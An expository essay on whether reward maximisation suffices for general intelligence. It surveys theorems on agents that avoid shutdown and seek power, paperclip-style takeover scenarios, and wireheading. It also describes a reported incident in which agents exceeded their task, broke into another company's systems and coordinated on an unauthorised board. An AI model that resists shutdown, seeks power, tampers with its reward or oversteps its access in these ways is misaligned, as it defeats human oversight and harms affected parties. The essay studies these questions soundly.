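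They apply the theorem to shutdown. Designers often represent a switched-off agent by one end state it can never leave, like the room behind the left door. If the agent could reach many other end states by staying on, avoiding shutdown is optimal for most rewards. In the video game Pac-Man, for example, a player caught by a ghost is stuck in a "game over" state, while a surviving player can still reach thousands of others. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, including many unrelated to the game's usual score.

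The theorem assumes that there are finitely many states, that the agent can see which one it is in and that its policy is optimal. The result also depends on how patient the agent is. An agent that cares only about the next step compares the room on the left with the hall on the right. If we draw the rewards for the room and the hall from the same distribution, it is equally likely to choose either.

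### Options are not abilities

The 3/4 result is about which door to take, and walking through a door requires very little ability. Behind the right door, the three end states might require unrelated skills, such as singing, swimming and algebra. An agent that wants the end state that requires singing only has to sing. So all the agents that go right share the subgoal of reaching the hall, but they may have almost nothing else in common.

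The theorem also doesn't cover acquiring abilities. Its agents already follow the best policy for whatever reward they have, so they can use every option the environment offers. A real agent standing in the hall has three options only if it can open the doors. Learning to open them would increase its options in an ordinary sense, but agents in the model never have to learn this.

Some options take skill to keep open. A Pac-Man player has to dodge the ghosts whether its reward is for eating dots or for sitting in a particular corner. This supports the robustness premise and fits the example of the squirrel and its hawks. But dodging ghosts is only one ability. Supporting the whole premise would require showing that staying alive or keeping options open takes most of the abilities that make up general intelligence, and bacteria and oaks stay alive without most of them.

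### Agents with random desires

Gallow asks what an agent would do if we picked its desires at random. He assigns each possible course of the world a degree of satisfaction, drawn independently and symmetrically around the same average. He proves that when the agent acts once and has no further choices, random desires are equally likely to favour either of any two acts.

This is consistent with the 3/4 result, because having more possible outcomes helps only an agent that can choose among them. Suppose that a die behind the right door, instead of a hall, decides which of the three end states the agent gets. The value of the right door is then the average of three random numbers, which is as likely to be below the single random number behind the left door as above it.

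When choices come in sequence, Gallow finds a bias towards acts that allow more choices later. In one of his examples, a game offers an agent a different prize each day and ends when the agent takes one. If there are ten prizes, the first is the best only one time in ten, so the agent will usually wait.

In many simple decisions, he also finds a bias towards keeping one's present desires. Another bias is towards acts that leave less to chance. An uncertain act mixes good outcomes with bad ones, so its value tends to be middling, while a certain outcome is more often the best or the worst on offer. This effect can be modest. In one illustration with three acts, the agent chooses the one that leaves least to chance about 38% of the time, the next about 33%, and the one that leaves most to chance about 29%.

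Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, resources or self-improvement. Self-improvement may even leave more to chance, because an agent can't easily predict what it will choose once it is more intelligent. To show that keeping choices open differs from survival, he imagines an agent that can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette. If it survives, it faces the same choice again. Because only roulette can lead to further choices, an agent with random desires will usually play.

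This weakens the robustness premise, because the items Gallow removes from Bostrom's list include the ones that would give agents with different goals similar abilities. However, his random desires are very strange, since the value of each possible world is independent of every other. An agent might love a world with seven pebbles, hate one with eight and be indifferent to nine. Silver and colleagues' rewards are much more orderly, since the agent usually gains from more pebbles, more food or more charge. For rewards like these, money and energy are useful far more often than Gallow's results would suggest. The premise would then hold for a large family of orderly rewards, which may be all an engineer needs.

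### Different goals, different kinds of power

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) partly defends instrumental convergence against Gallow and Thorstad. He defines an agent's power as the range of probability distributions over outcomes that it can bring about. If one situation offers everything a second does and more, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose the first. If the first extends the agent's range in every direction, the agent will almost certainly choose it.

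Several items on the usual list fit this definition. Survival hardly ever removes an option, because a surviving agent can always do nothing, which has roughly the same effect as being dead. An agent that receives free information can ignore it and act as it would have anyway. Extra money or computing power may help with whatever the agent wants, although Tarsney admits that this claim is considerably idealised.

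Real choices usually involve trade-offs, which limits these results. An agent that spends a year earning money can't spend the same year learning to swim. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of situations by power can predict what agents with random goals will prefer, unless we know something about how their goals arise.

His proof compares two kinds of influence. With four possible outcomes, for example, the first kind lets the agent choose one outcome to rule out, leaving the other three equally likely. The second lets it choose one outcome and raise its probability to 1/2, leaving each of the others at 1/6.

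| Agent | Expected utility if it rules out one outcome | Expected utility if it boosts one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please (three outcomes worth 1, one worth 0) | 1 | 5/6 |
| Hard to please (one outcome worth 1, three worth 0) | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The agent that is easy to please wants protection from the one bad outcome, and the agent that is hard to please wants help reaching the one good outcome. They would presumably also develop different abilities. A robot that only needs to avoid running out of power has reason to become cautious and good at repairs, while a robot that wants to build the world's tallest tower has reason to become ambitious and good at raising money.

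The differences shrink as an agent approaches absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Both agents would welcome it. Tarsney therefore expects instrumental convergence to be most useful for predicting agents that have a good chance of near-absolute power, unless they already expect to do very well or would lose a lot by trying. It may have little predictive value in a world of many competing agents, where none can hope for such power. Squirrels and all other animals are in that position. The robustness premise may be most plausible for agents far more capable than any that Silver and colleagues use as examples.

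### How to count rewards

The theorem of Turner and colleagues depends on counting, and Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that we can learn little about real agents from the counts. He proposes replacing the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave, where it does things like counting sheep. In the example with the doors, we could put five sheep-counting rooms behind the left door. Five of the eight end states would then be on the left, so the best one would be there with probability 5/8. The reasoning used to show that most agents resist shutdown would therefore also show that most choose to enter Dreamland.

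If that is right, designers have an easy way to stop agents from resisting shutdown. If it is wrong, presumably because a clever agent would see that the five rooms are much the same, the number of rooms is not a good guide to what agents do.

A defender can reply that rooms with no important difference between them should get the same reward. The five rooms then count as one, and the probability of going right returns to 3/4. This is sensible, but it requires knowing which differences matter to the agent, and so knowing something about its reward. The robustness premise has the same difficulty, because "almost any reward" has no definite meaning without a way to count rewards, and Silver and colleagues don't give one.

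Thorstad also objects to the use of permutations. He imagines he could help an old lady across the street, rob her, blackmail her or murder her, and he values these outcomes at 1, −100, −150 and −500. If we shuffle the four numbers, 18 of the 24 arrangements make a crime the best option. But his preference for helping isn't a matter of luck, because his upbringing didn't assign his values at random, just as training doesn't assign an AI system's values at random.

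Turner and colleagues partly anticipate this. They note that designers usually try to specify a good reward, but reply that it may still be hard to find one that doesn't encourage bad kinds of power-seeking. That is plausible, but the theorem doesn't show it.

Thorstad's objection weakens predictions about how AI systems will behave more than it weakens the robustness premise. To predict what a system will do, we need to know which goals its training is likely to produce. The robustness premise is about what would happen under a different reward, even one that nobody is likely to use, so comparing permuted rewards is a reasonable way to examine the premise.

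### From optimal agents to trained ones

Turner and colleagues admitted that even superhuman learned policies are rarely optimal in complicated environments. Even on the playground slide, someone relying on a theorem about optimal policies would have wrongly predicted that the short-sighted learner would keep climbing.

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), by Turner and Prasad Tadepalli, drops the assumption that the agent is optimal. It extends the result to a wide range of decision-makers whose choices can be redirected towards other outcomes by changing a parameter, such as the reward. Suppose an agent finds the best of the four end states half the time and otherwise tosses a coin between the two doors. It goes right with probability 0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.625, which is less than the optimal agent's 0.75 but still more than 0.5.

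This doesn't settle what trained agents do. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), predicts power-seeking only "insofar as learned policies optimize the reward function they were trained on". Turner has since become much more doubtful about using optimal policies to predict how trained ones behave, partly because a trained agent may not end up pursuing its reward. The same doubt applies to the robustness premise. The optimal policies for two rewards might require nearly identical abilities, but agents trained on those rewards might learn different shortcuts and share few abilities.

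### Great ability and trivial goals

Vamplew and colleagues point out that the pebble collector that builds a corporation resembles Bostrom's famous warning about an AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Bostrom's imagined agent becomes extremely capable, turns everything it can reach into paperclips or paperclip factories, and gets rid of people because they might switch it off and because their atoms are useful. Silver and colleagues offer the pebble collector as a hopeful example because even a trivial reward might produce great intelligence, and Bostrom's example is a warning for the same reason.

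Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. The robustness premise leads to a very similar conclusion. If rewards for pebbles, clean kitchens and battery life would all produce general intelligence, then we can infer almost nothing about which of them an agent is pursuing from its general intelligence. In particular, we can't infer that it cares about people. If Silver and colleagues are right, the choice of reward matters less for ability but more for safety.

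An argument for catastrophe also has to show that agents would go as far as trying to rule the world. Thorstad points out that most people want money, but few would rob a bank for it and hardly any seek that much power. Turner and colleagues conjecture, but don't prove, that very patient optimal agents tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. One agent's power also doesn't always reduce another's. Tarsney describes friends ordering a pizza who all like the same toppings and would all give way to anyone who suggested something else, so each of them has absolute power over the pizza. Conflict arises when agents want different things and won't give way, and a pebble collector may well want different things from people who live on a pebble beach.

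METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reported in August 2026 that OpenAI agents had gone far beyond their task during a cybersecurity evaluation in July, breaking into another company's systems and coordinating on an unauthorised message board. This is evidence that trained agents can seek access, information and each other's help as subgoals without being told to. But these agents had similar training and tasks, so the incident isn't evidence that agents with very different goals would do the same.

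Thorstad is fairly optimistic about language models because they understand moral reasons. He told OpenAI's GPT-4o to suppose that it was superintelligent and aimed only to cure cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused, explaining that its purpose was to save lives. An answer in a conversation is weak evidence of what a system would do with real power. But even if Thorstad is right, language models learned their moral understanding from human text, which Silver and colleagues hope to do without. A pebble collector that learned only from its reward would have reason to find out what people value when this helped it collect pebbles, but no evident reason to share those values.

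## Can a single number stand for everything an intelligent agent pursues?

A pebble collector's goal is easy to express as a number, because somebody can count the pebbles. An animal has to eat, drink, avoid injury and get on with others of its kind, and it is less obvious that one number can represent all of this. *Scalar reward is not enough* therefore challenges the expressibility premise, which is that one scalar reward can represent the agent's goal. Vamplew and colleagues argue that weighing conflicting objectives is a critical part of intelligence, and that an agent should receive a separate reward for each objective. Silver and colleagues had anticipated this objection, arguing that a scalar reward can represent a weighted combination of objectives.

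### Food, water and weighted sums

Suppose a squirrel can spend a dry summer in one of three places. The wood provides 10 units of food and no water, the river bank provides 10 units of water and no food, and the farm provides 4 units of each. We combine food and water into one reward by giving food a weight w between 0 and 1 and water a weight of 1 − w.

| Weight on food | Wood (10, 0) | River bank (0, 10) | Farm (4, 4) |
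|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 3 | 7 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| 0.7 | 7 | 3 | 4 |

The scores for the wood and the river bank, 10w and 10(1 − w), always add up to 10, so one of them is at least 5. The farm always scores 4, so the squirrel never chooses it. But a squirrel that cares about whichever it has less of, food or water, would choose the farm, because the farm gives it 4 of each and the other two places each give it 0 of one.

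Vamplew and colleagues describe the general problem, which is that the curve of best available trade-offs between two objectives may bend inwards in places, and no weighting of the objectives selects the options there. If the farm provided 6 units of each, it would lie outside the inward bend, and equal weights would select it.

Tossing a coin to choose between the wood and the river bank gives a better average than the farm, 5 units each of food and water, but the squirrel still spends the summer without one or the other. The farm is the best choice only if we care about each summer and not just the average.

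The difficulty comes from adding the objectives together, not from using a single number. If the reward is the smaller of the two amounts, the three places score 0, 0 and 4, and the squirrel goes to the farm. However, rewards arrive one step at a time. If the squirrel eats in the morning and drinks in the afternoon, the smaller amount is zero at every step, so the afternoon's reward has to take account of the morning's meal. A real squirrel's stomach is still full in the afternoon, and since its body is part of the environment, the reward can depend on how hungry and thirsty the squirrel is at that moment.

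### Objectives that always come first

Some preferences are lexicographic, which means that they rank options the way a dictionary orders words. "Azure" comes before "bad" because of its first letter, and later letters count only when the earlier ones are the same. A kitchen robot with lexicographic preferences might put children's safety before cleanliness. It would accept any loss of cleanliness for the slightest reduction in risk, and would consider cleanliness only when choosing between equally safe options.

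According to *Scalar reward is not enough*, no scalar can represent a lexicographic preference, such as a cleaning robot's preference for lower accident risk over any gain in cleanliness. This is true if the risk can vary by arbitrarily small amounts. Suppose cleanliness ranges from 0 to 100, and we subtract a penalty multiplied by the probability of an accident. For a one-in-a-million difference in risk to outweigh any difference in cleanliness, the penalty must exceed 100 million. For a one-in-a-billion difference, it must exceed 100 billion, and no penalty is large enough for every difference. But if the robot has a finite number of policies to choose from, there is a smallest nonzero difference in risk, and a large enough penalty ranks the policies correctly.

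When people say that safety comes first, they usually mean something closer to a large but finite penalty for harm than to a strict lexicographic ordering, in which no amount of cleaning could justify any added risk. Almost everything a robot does in a kitchen carries some risk to somebody, so a robot that followed the strict ordering would probably never clean.

### Hunger, pain and dopamine

Vamplew and colleagues argue that animals have several reward signals, as we would expect if intelligence needs more than one. Mammals have separate drives for food, water, sex and social bonding. Even salt has several signals, which come from taste receptors, swallowing and detectors that monitor the concentration of the blood. The drives also work on different time scales. An animal has to respond to pain immediately, but can put off eating for hours or days. Vamplew and colleagues conclude that no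 single reward signal could combine such objectives.

A single number can combine things that change at different speeds, just as a household budget includes both daily groceries and annual insurance. For example, a reward that falls sharply with injury and gradually with hunger would make an animal deal with the injury first.

Vamplew and colleagues point out that dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, appears to signal reward prediction error, the difference between the reward an animal gets and the reward it expected. If a squirrel expects three nuts and finds five, the error is +2. If it expects five and finds five, the error is zero and there is no dopamine response, although the meal is just as good. So although dopamine might seem to be a universal reward signal, it isn't the reward itself.

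This doesn't count against a scalar reward, however, because many reinforcement learning programs use one to calculate the same kind of error. Byrnes offers a better objection. In his account, the brain has several kinds of dopamine signal. Some concern basic goals, some concern movements, and others correct errors as a teacher would. If he is right, the brain doesn't have a single prediction error from which we could infer a single reward.

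Vamplew and colleagues accept that a region at the front of the brain may represent something like a common currency for value. They object that the relative values change, since food is worth more to a hungry animal and water is worth more to a thirsty one. But a scalar reward can depend on the animal's state, so a nut could be worth 5 to a squirrel when it is starving and 1 when it is full.

The biological evidence is therefore good evidence against a single reward signal in the brain, but weaker against describing an animal's behaviour with a single number. Vamplew and colleagues also accept that evolution produced all these drives while optimising only for reproductive fitness. This shows that several internal rewards can serve one external objective, at least when those rewards evolved.

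### Tasks that a simple reward can't express

The mathematical results mostly concern Markov rewards, the standard kind in reinforcement learning. A Markov reward depends only on the current state, the action and perhaps the next state, not on anything that happened earlier.

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) asked which tasks a Markov reward can express. (Precup and Singh, who co-wrote "Reward is enough", also worked on this paper.) In their setup, Alice has a task in mind, and Bob learns from whatever reward she gives him. Alice's task might be a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of trajectories, which are sequences of states and actions. For each kind of task, the paper proves that there are some that no Markov reward can express.

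One of their examples is the instruction to cross a grid by always moving in the same direction, whichever of the four it is. A simpler case shows why such an instruction is difficult to express as a Markov reward. A robot goes back and forth between the kitchen and the hall, playing jazz or opera in each. Alice wants different music in the two rooms but doesn't mind which room gets which. A Markov reward assigns a fixed amount to each of the four combinations of room and music. The two acceptable arrangements together have the same total reward as the two unacceptable ones, because each pair uses all four amounts once. At least one unacceptable arrangement must therefore be rewarded at least as much as an acceptable one.

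These failures also occur outside carefully chosen examples. Abel and colleagues generated random sets of acceptable policies for small environments, most of which had four states and three actions, and found some inexpressible sets in nearly every condition. Sets whose policies differed more were harder to express. Random tasks may not resemble the ones people care about, so we can't infer from these results how often a real designer would face this problem.

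The same paper gives an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward for a known environment or reports that none exists. But even if a task can be expressed with a reward in each of several environments, there may be no single reward that works in all of them. Alice may therefore need to know which environment Bob will be in.

The problem disappears if only one policy is acceptable and that policy is deterministic and depends only on the current state. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, note that a Markov reward can make any such policy optimal. The designer can reward the agent for each action the policy prescribes. This does little to help the argument about general intelligence, because Silver and colleagues are interested in abilities that appear without anyone rewarding them directly.

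### Rankings, risks and possibilities

Skalse and Abate set a higher standard by requiring the reward to rank every policy correctly, including the bad ones. They argue that a robot learning a complicated task will probably never find the best policy, so the reward also has to rank the better of two mediocre ones higher.

By this standard, they prove that a Markov reward can express a combination of objectives only if the combination is equivalent to a weighted sum. This excludes lexicographic rankings and rankings by the worst score, apart from degenerate cases, such as when the same objective always has the worst score. It also excludes most tasks with a threshold, such as cleaning as much as possible while keeping noise below a certain level.

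Attitudes to risk cause a similar problem. Suppose a squirrel can take 5 nuts for certain or gamble on an even chance of 11 nuts or none. The gamble has a higher average, 5.5, but a cautious squirrel may prefer the 5. One way to model caution is to make each extra nut count for less, for example by valuing a total of n nuts at √n.

| Nuts already stored | Value of taking 5 | Average value of the gamble | Better choice |
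|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.24 | 1.66 | Take 5 |
| 100 | 10.25 | 10.27 | Gamble |

The better choice depends on how many nuts the squirrel has already collected, and a Markov reward can't take this into account unless the store is part of the current state. More generally, Skalse and Abate prove that for discounts of 0.5 or more, if two Markov rewards rank all conceivable trajectories in the same order, their returns differ only in scale and starting point. A designer therefore can't make an agent cautious about its total reward by replacing one Markov reward with another. Some environments allow exceptions, but using them requires detailed knowledge of the environment. Silver and colleagues say that a scalar reward can represent risk-averse preferences, but this is true only if something keeps track of the past.

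Other tasks concern what an agent could do and not just what it does. For example, an owner might tell a robot always to remain able to get back to its charger. The robot doesn't have to go back, but it mustn't enter a room it can't leave. Skalse and Abate call such tasks modal, and prove that an ordinary reward can express any of them if the environment is fixed. The designer could list the rooms that have no way out and penalise the robot for entering them. But the list will be wrong if somebody changes a lock. No single ordinary reward expresses a modal task in every environment, unless the task is trivial and doesn't really depend on what is possible.

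### When a reward does exist

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* treats a goal as a set of preferences between possible histories, or between gambles over them. It states that a Markov reward can express a goal exactly when these preferences meet five conditions.

1. Completeness: for any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
2. Transitivity: if it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, then it likes A at least as much as C.
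3. Independence: if it prefers A to B, it still does when each comes with the same chance of getting C instead.
4. Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
5. Temporal γ-indifference: putting the same experience t before two possible futures multiplies the difference in value between them by a factor γ(t), which lies between 0 and 1 and depends only on t.

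A Markov reward exists if and only if all five hold. The value of an experience t followed by a history h is then

u(t · h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

where r(t) is the reward for t. This is the usual sum of discounted rewards, except that the discount can vary from one experience to another.

The conditions help explain why the earlier examples fail. Alice prefers opera in the hall if her robot has just played jazz in the kitchen, and jazz if it has just played opera. This violates the fifth condition, under which earlier events can only shrink the difference between two futures, not reverse her preference. The strictly lexicographic robot violates continuity, because it ranks even a minute chance of an accident as worse than any amount of dirt. Someone who cannot compare justice with mercy, rather than being indifferent between them, violates completeness.

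Limits on averages can violate independence. Suppose an owner wants as many rooms cleaned as possible, but no more than one broken plate a day on average. Robot A cleans 5 rooms a day and breaks one plate, while robot B cleans 10 and breaks two, so the owner chooses A. Now suppose a daily coin toss decides whether the robot works. On average, A cleans 2.5 rooms a day and breaks half a plate, while B cleans 5 and breaks one. B is now within the limit and cleans more, so the owner switches to B, even though the change was the same for both robots. Many people would find the owner's rule sensible, so it isn't obvious that every reasonable goal meets the conditions.

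The fifth condition is unnecessary if the reward can depend on the whole history. The reward for each new experience can then be the amount by which it increases the value of the history so far:

r(t; h) = u(h · t) − u(h)

Suppose the value of a squirrel's day is the smaller of the amounts it has eaten and drunk, and each reward is the increase in that value. Eating one unit in the morning earns nothing because the squirrel hasn't drunk anything yet. Drinking one unit in the afternoon raises the smaller amount from 0 to 1 and earns a reward of 1. The same method works for the cautious squirrel, whose reward for each nut is the increase in the square root of its total.

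The drawback is that, in general, calculating the reward requires remembering the whole history. In these examples, a short summary is enough, such as the number of nuts so far or the last piece of music. More complicated goals might need more memory than any real agent or designer has.

In their 2021 paper, Silver and colleagues let the reward depend on the whole history rather than requiring it to be Markov, so most of the counterexamples from Abel and colleagues and from Skalse and Abate don't apply. Goals that violate one of the first four conditions remain a problem.

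### One expressible goal is enough for the argument

The argument for general intelligence needs only one goal that a reward can express and that demands many abilities, so a goal that no reward can express isn't a counterexample. A reward of +1 for each pebble meets all five conditions, and so does +1 for each day an animal stays alive.

The reward for staying alive also solves the squirrel's problem with food and water. If it would die of thirst in the wood and starve on the river bank, it earns the most reward at the farm. The weighted sum failed because it treated food and water as ends in themselves and let plenty of one make up for having none of the other. If food and water are subgoals of survival, the environment determines how to trade them off, and the squirrel has to learn that trade-off to earn its reward. Caution can arise in the same way. A pebble collector that cares only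 about its average haul may be very careful with fuel, because a boat that runs out at sea brings back no pebbles.

An objection to the argument would have to show that some important ability can't arise from one expressible goal. Vamplew and colleagues come close to such an objection. They accept that a scalar reward is enough for knowledge, learning and imitation, and for agents to develop a language. But they doubt that it can account for the full complexity of human language, in which a speaker may want to persuade someone without losing their trust. They think such language is far more likely to come from an agent with several objectives. However, a pebble collector that will need the same helpers next year has a reason to keep their trust, even though its only reward is for pebbles. Separate rewards might make this easier to learn, but that concerns training rather than what a number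 can represent.

The broader claim that all natural intelligence can be understood as maximising reward is easier to challenge because it requires a suitable reward for every intelligent animal. A person with truly incomparable values would be a problem for it. Vamplew and colleagues describe people's moral objectives as irreducible and irreconcilable. If they are right, a reward might still explain how people got most of their abilities, but it wouldn't fully describe what people use them for.

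Expressibility also matters much more for Silver and Sutton's later proposal to turn each user's wishes into a reward. Their agent has to pursue whatever its users want, so a reward for collecting pebbles isn't enough. One user might ask it to be careful with her savings, and another might ask it to keep his career options open. The rewards for these requests would have to depend on how much money she already has and which jobs he could still get. If they measured only this month's profit or salary, the agent could become very capable and still do the wrong thing.

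## Can the abilities be learned from one reward signal?

A reward of +1 for each day alive expresses the goal of survival exactly, but an animal could learn almost nothing from it. For the learnability premise to hold, the reward must therefore represent the right goal, and the agent must also be able to learn from it how to achieve that goal.

### Rare rewards

Suppose a squirrel finds a feeder with 20 levers that each move left or right, and the feeder opens only when all 20 are in the correct position. A random attempt has a 1 in 2^20 (1,048,576) chance of success, so a squirrel that makes one attempt a day would wait nearly 2,900 years on average for its first nut. Never repeating a combination would only halve the average wait.

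Now suppose the feeder clicks after every correct push. The squirrel can guess at one lever until it hears a click, which takes two pushes on average, and then move on to the next. It needs about 40 pushes for the whole feeder, or about 30 if it remembers that a lever that didn't click when pushed left must go right.

The click helps so much because it gives the squirrel more information. Finding out which of two equally likely things is true provides one bit, and the combination is 20 bits long. With the clicks, the first push on each lever provides a full bit. An attempt at the silent feeder provides about 0.00002 bits on average, because the squirrel was almost certain to fail.

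Silver and colleagues agree that for long streams of experience, "without intermediate feedback, learning is not possible". But a reward can be zero at nearly every step. AlphaZero's reward is zero until the last move of a game. This does little harm because the program plays against itself, and when two equally bad players meet, one of them often wins. A squirrel at the silent feeder has no such opponent, so it can't get early rewards this way.

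### Learning from death

Survival is an especially poor reward signal to learn from. Potapov, Rodionov and colleagues (2012), in *Cognitive Bias for Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, point out that a direct measure of survival has only two values, "alive" and "dead". A single agent has no experience of being dead, so without prior knowledge it can't predict what would kill it. If it gets +1 for each day alive, it gets the same reward on a day it runs from a lion as on a day it walks past a sleeping one. The reward changes only when the agent dies, and by then it can no longer learn.

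According to Potapov and colleagues, only the evolution of many agents can optimise such a signal, because selection doesn't need any animal to learn from its own death. But rare rewards can also be a problem for selection. If staying alive required 20 independent habits, and a squirrel with 19 of them died as quickly as one with none, only about one random squirrel in a million would survive. Selection works much better when each habit slightly improves the odds of survival on its own.

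Designers can also let artificial agents die repeatedly. When a character dies in a video game, the program that controls it survives and can use that experience in the next game. Silver and colleagues' definition of an environment allows such resets, but their argument about general intelligence concerns one continuous stream of experience in a single world. A robot that drives off a real cliff can't try again unless its designers have copied its memory and built another robot.

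Mathematical guarantees are also of limited use when a learner can die. Proofs that a learner will find the optimal policy usually assume that it keeps trying every action in every situation. As Turner (2022) remarks in *Reward is not the optimization target*, an AI system that tried every action even once would quickly kill itself.

The remaining option is to give the agent a proxy that changes before the agent dies. Pain usually means that an animal is getting closer to death, and pleasure that it is getting further away. Potapov and colleagues call these signals heuristics because they are sometimes wrong. They think that only an abstract fear of death lets someone with an infected tooth accept the extra pain that survival may require. They also suggest building in curiosity. An agent could in principle discover that gathering knowledge helps it survive, but it would have to live long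 enough to do so.

A robot rewarded for its battery level learns more easily than one rewarded for staying switched on, because the battery runs down gradually. Both rewards might require the same abilities, as the robustness premise says, but a real learner might acquire them from only one. The choice of reward may therefore matter a great deal for what a robot learns, even if it matters little for what an optimal agent can do.

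### A dead end near the goal

Frequent feedback can also be misleading. In 2011, Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley published experiments with a simulated robot in a maze. A small neural network steered the robot, using six sensors for the distance to the walls and four for the rough direction of the goal. An evolutionary algorithm scored each network, favoured the highest scorers as parents, and randomly changed their offspring. It could test up to 250,000 networks in each run.

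Lehman and Stanley compared three ways of scoring the networks. One gave a higher score the closer the robot finished to the goal. Another ignored the goal completely and rewarded novelty, which they measured as

ρ(x) = (1/k) Σ dist(x, μ_i)

Here x is where the robot finished, the μ_i are the k nearest places where other robots had finished, and dist is the squared distance between two places. If k is 3 and the nearest finishes are 1, 2 and 3 units away, the score is (1 + 4 + 9)/3, or about 4.7. If they are 10, 11 and 12 units away, it is about 122. As a control, a third version assigned scores at random.

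| Basis of the score | Medium maze: runs solved | Medium maze: average networks tested | Hard maze: runs solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the goal | 40 of 40 | 56,334 | 3 of 40 |
| Novelty | 40 of 40 | 18,274 | 39 of 40 |
| Chance | 21 of 40 | (many runs failed) | 4 of 40 |

In the hard maze, scoring robots by their closeness to the goal was no better than choosing at random. Some dead ends came close to the goal, while the real route first led away from it. Suppose a robot in a dead end finishes 10 units from the goal and a robot on the first part of the real route finishes 40 units away. Scoring by closeness favours the robot in the dead end and tends to eliminate the one on the real route. Under the novelty score, once a few robots have finished in the dead end, finishing there again scores very little, so the search spreads to the rest of the maze and eventually reaches the goal.

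The pebble collector may face a similar problem. Walking along the beach with a bucket brings in pebbles every day. Founding a pebble-collecting corporation would mean months of meetings and very few pebbles, so a learner that follows its daily reward may never found one, even if the corporation would collect a thousand times as many. Lehman and Stanley's *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* claims more generally that the more ambitious an objective is, the less a searcher can learn from whether its score is going up or down.

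A defender of reward could correctly object that closeness was only a proxy for reaching the goal, and that a reward of 1 for reaching it and 0 otherwise would not have favoured the dead end. But that reward would have been rare, like the nut in the silent feeder. The designer has to choose between an accurate reward that is rare and a frequent one that may mislead.

Novelty isn't a general solution either. When Lehman and Stanley removed two of the maze's outer walls, novelty search solved it in only 5 of 100 runs, compared with 2 of 100 when the search rewarded closeness to the goal. Without those walls, a robot could keep reaching new places just by wandering off. The natural world has few such boundaries, so an agent that looked only for novelty there could spend its whole life finding new things that don't help it. The richness that should make one reward require many abilities therefore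 also makes undirected exploration less useful.

Combining the designer's reward with curiosity seems more promising. Silver and colleagues note that an agent's internal reward may differ from its designer's goal, as long as it serves that goal, and curiosity could be such a reward. The agent would then learn much of what it needs from curiosity, with success still defined by the designer's reward.

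Lehman and Stanley also drew on a debate in biology in which Stephen Jay Gould argued that selection mostly doesn't explain why some organisms became so complex. No organism can be simpler than the simplest working cell, so a lineage that starts near that limit and changes at random can only move towards greater complexity. If Gould was right, the pursuit of reproductive success explains less of this complexity than Silver and colleagues claim, although those organisms still had to survive selection.

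### Birdsong and spiders

So far, we have assumed that one signal trains the whole agent. In *Reward Is Not Enough*, Byrnes argues that different parts of a mind may need different signals. He imagines designing the brain of a songbird that has an innate ability to judge songs. The part that controls the song should get more reward when the song is better. But the bird also has to decide how much time to spend practising, and it needs more practice when it sings badly, so the part that makes this decision should get more reward for practising when the song is worse.

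A single signal can't satisfy both rules. If bad songs earn more, the bird learns to sing badly, and if good songs earn more, a poor singer has little reason to practise. Byrnes proposes sending one signal to the brain area that controls the song and another to the area that controls when the bird practises. He thinks real songbirds work this way, based on research by the neuroscientists Fee and Goldberg.

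One reply is that a far-sighted bird needs only one reward, because practice eventually earns more than foraging. Suppose practice earns 2 units on the first day and one more each day until it reaches 10, while foraging always earns 5. After seven days, both have earned 35 units. After 30 days, practice has earned 264 and foraging 150. A bird that compares whole months will choose to practise. However, it must first practise for three days while earning less than it would from foraging, without knowing that its song will improve. With the separate signal, the bird doesn't have to discover that practice eventually earns more.

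Byrnes's other example concerns beliefs. He imagines a man named Ned whose brain has been redesigned so that after anything bad happens, it adjusts all its connections to make the bad signal less likely in similar situations. On a camping trip, Ned wakes to a scuttling sound and sees a huge spider running towards him. The adjustment might teach him to zip up his tent, but it also changes the parts of his brain that interpret sights and sounds. Ned would have avoided the fright if he had mistaken the spider for a leaf, so the adjustment could also make him worse at noticing spiders.

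This is wishful thinking, and Byrnes concludes that the parts of a mind that form beliefs should learn from whether their predictions come true, not from reward. Many reinforcement learning programs already have a similar division. One part, the actor, learns to choose actions that lead to more reward than expected. Another, the critic, learns to predict the reward accurately, even when the prediction is low.

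If Ned stopped noticing spiders, one might eventually bite him, and a reward that counted bites could correct the mistake. This reply works when the negative signal comes from outside, but not when it depends on Ned's own interpretation, as fear does. If he mistakes a spider for a leaf, he won't be afraid. In the extreme case, known as wireheading, an agent gets its reward by tampering with the reward signal. As Byrnes points out, no reward can teach an agent that wireheading is bad, because wireheading by definition brings a very high reward.

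A more ambitious reply is that a better learning algorithm could find the right division of signals. An outer process could try many ways of distributing signals within the agent and keep whichever earned the most reward over a lifetime. Natural selection presumably did this for the songbird. Byrnes agrees that such a process can work, but he thinks this makes the claim trivial, since the existence of people already proves it. The outer process also has to run many lifetimes to compare the arrangements, so this approach gives up the promise of one agent that learns everything from one life.

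Byrnes also considers whether Silver and colleagues might call a system with several signals a more sophisticated reinforcement learning algorithm. That seems to be roughly their view, so the two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. One reward can determine how well an agent is doing overall while parts of the agent learn from other signals.

### Does the agent want its reward?

Turner argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that an agent trained on a reward usually won't come to seek that reward. He calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably prefers reward without the completed task to the completed task without reward. Suppose a person trains a robot to tidy up by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. A reward optimiser would leave the rubbish on the floor and press the button itself if it could.

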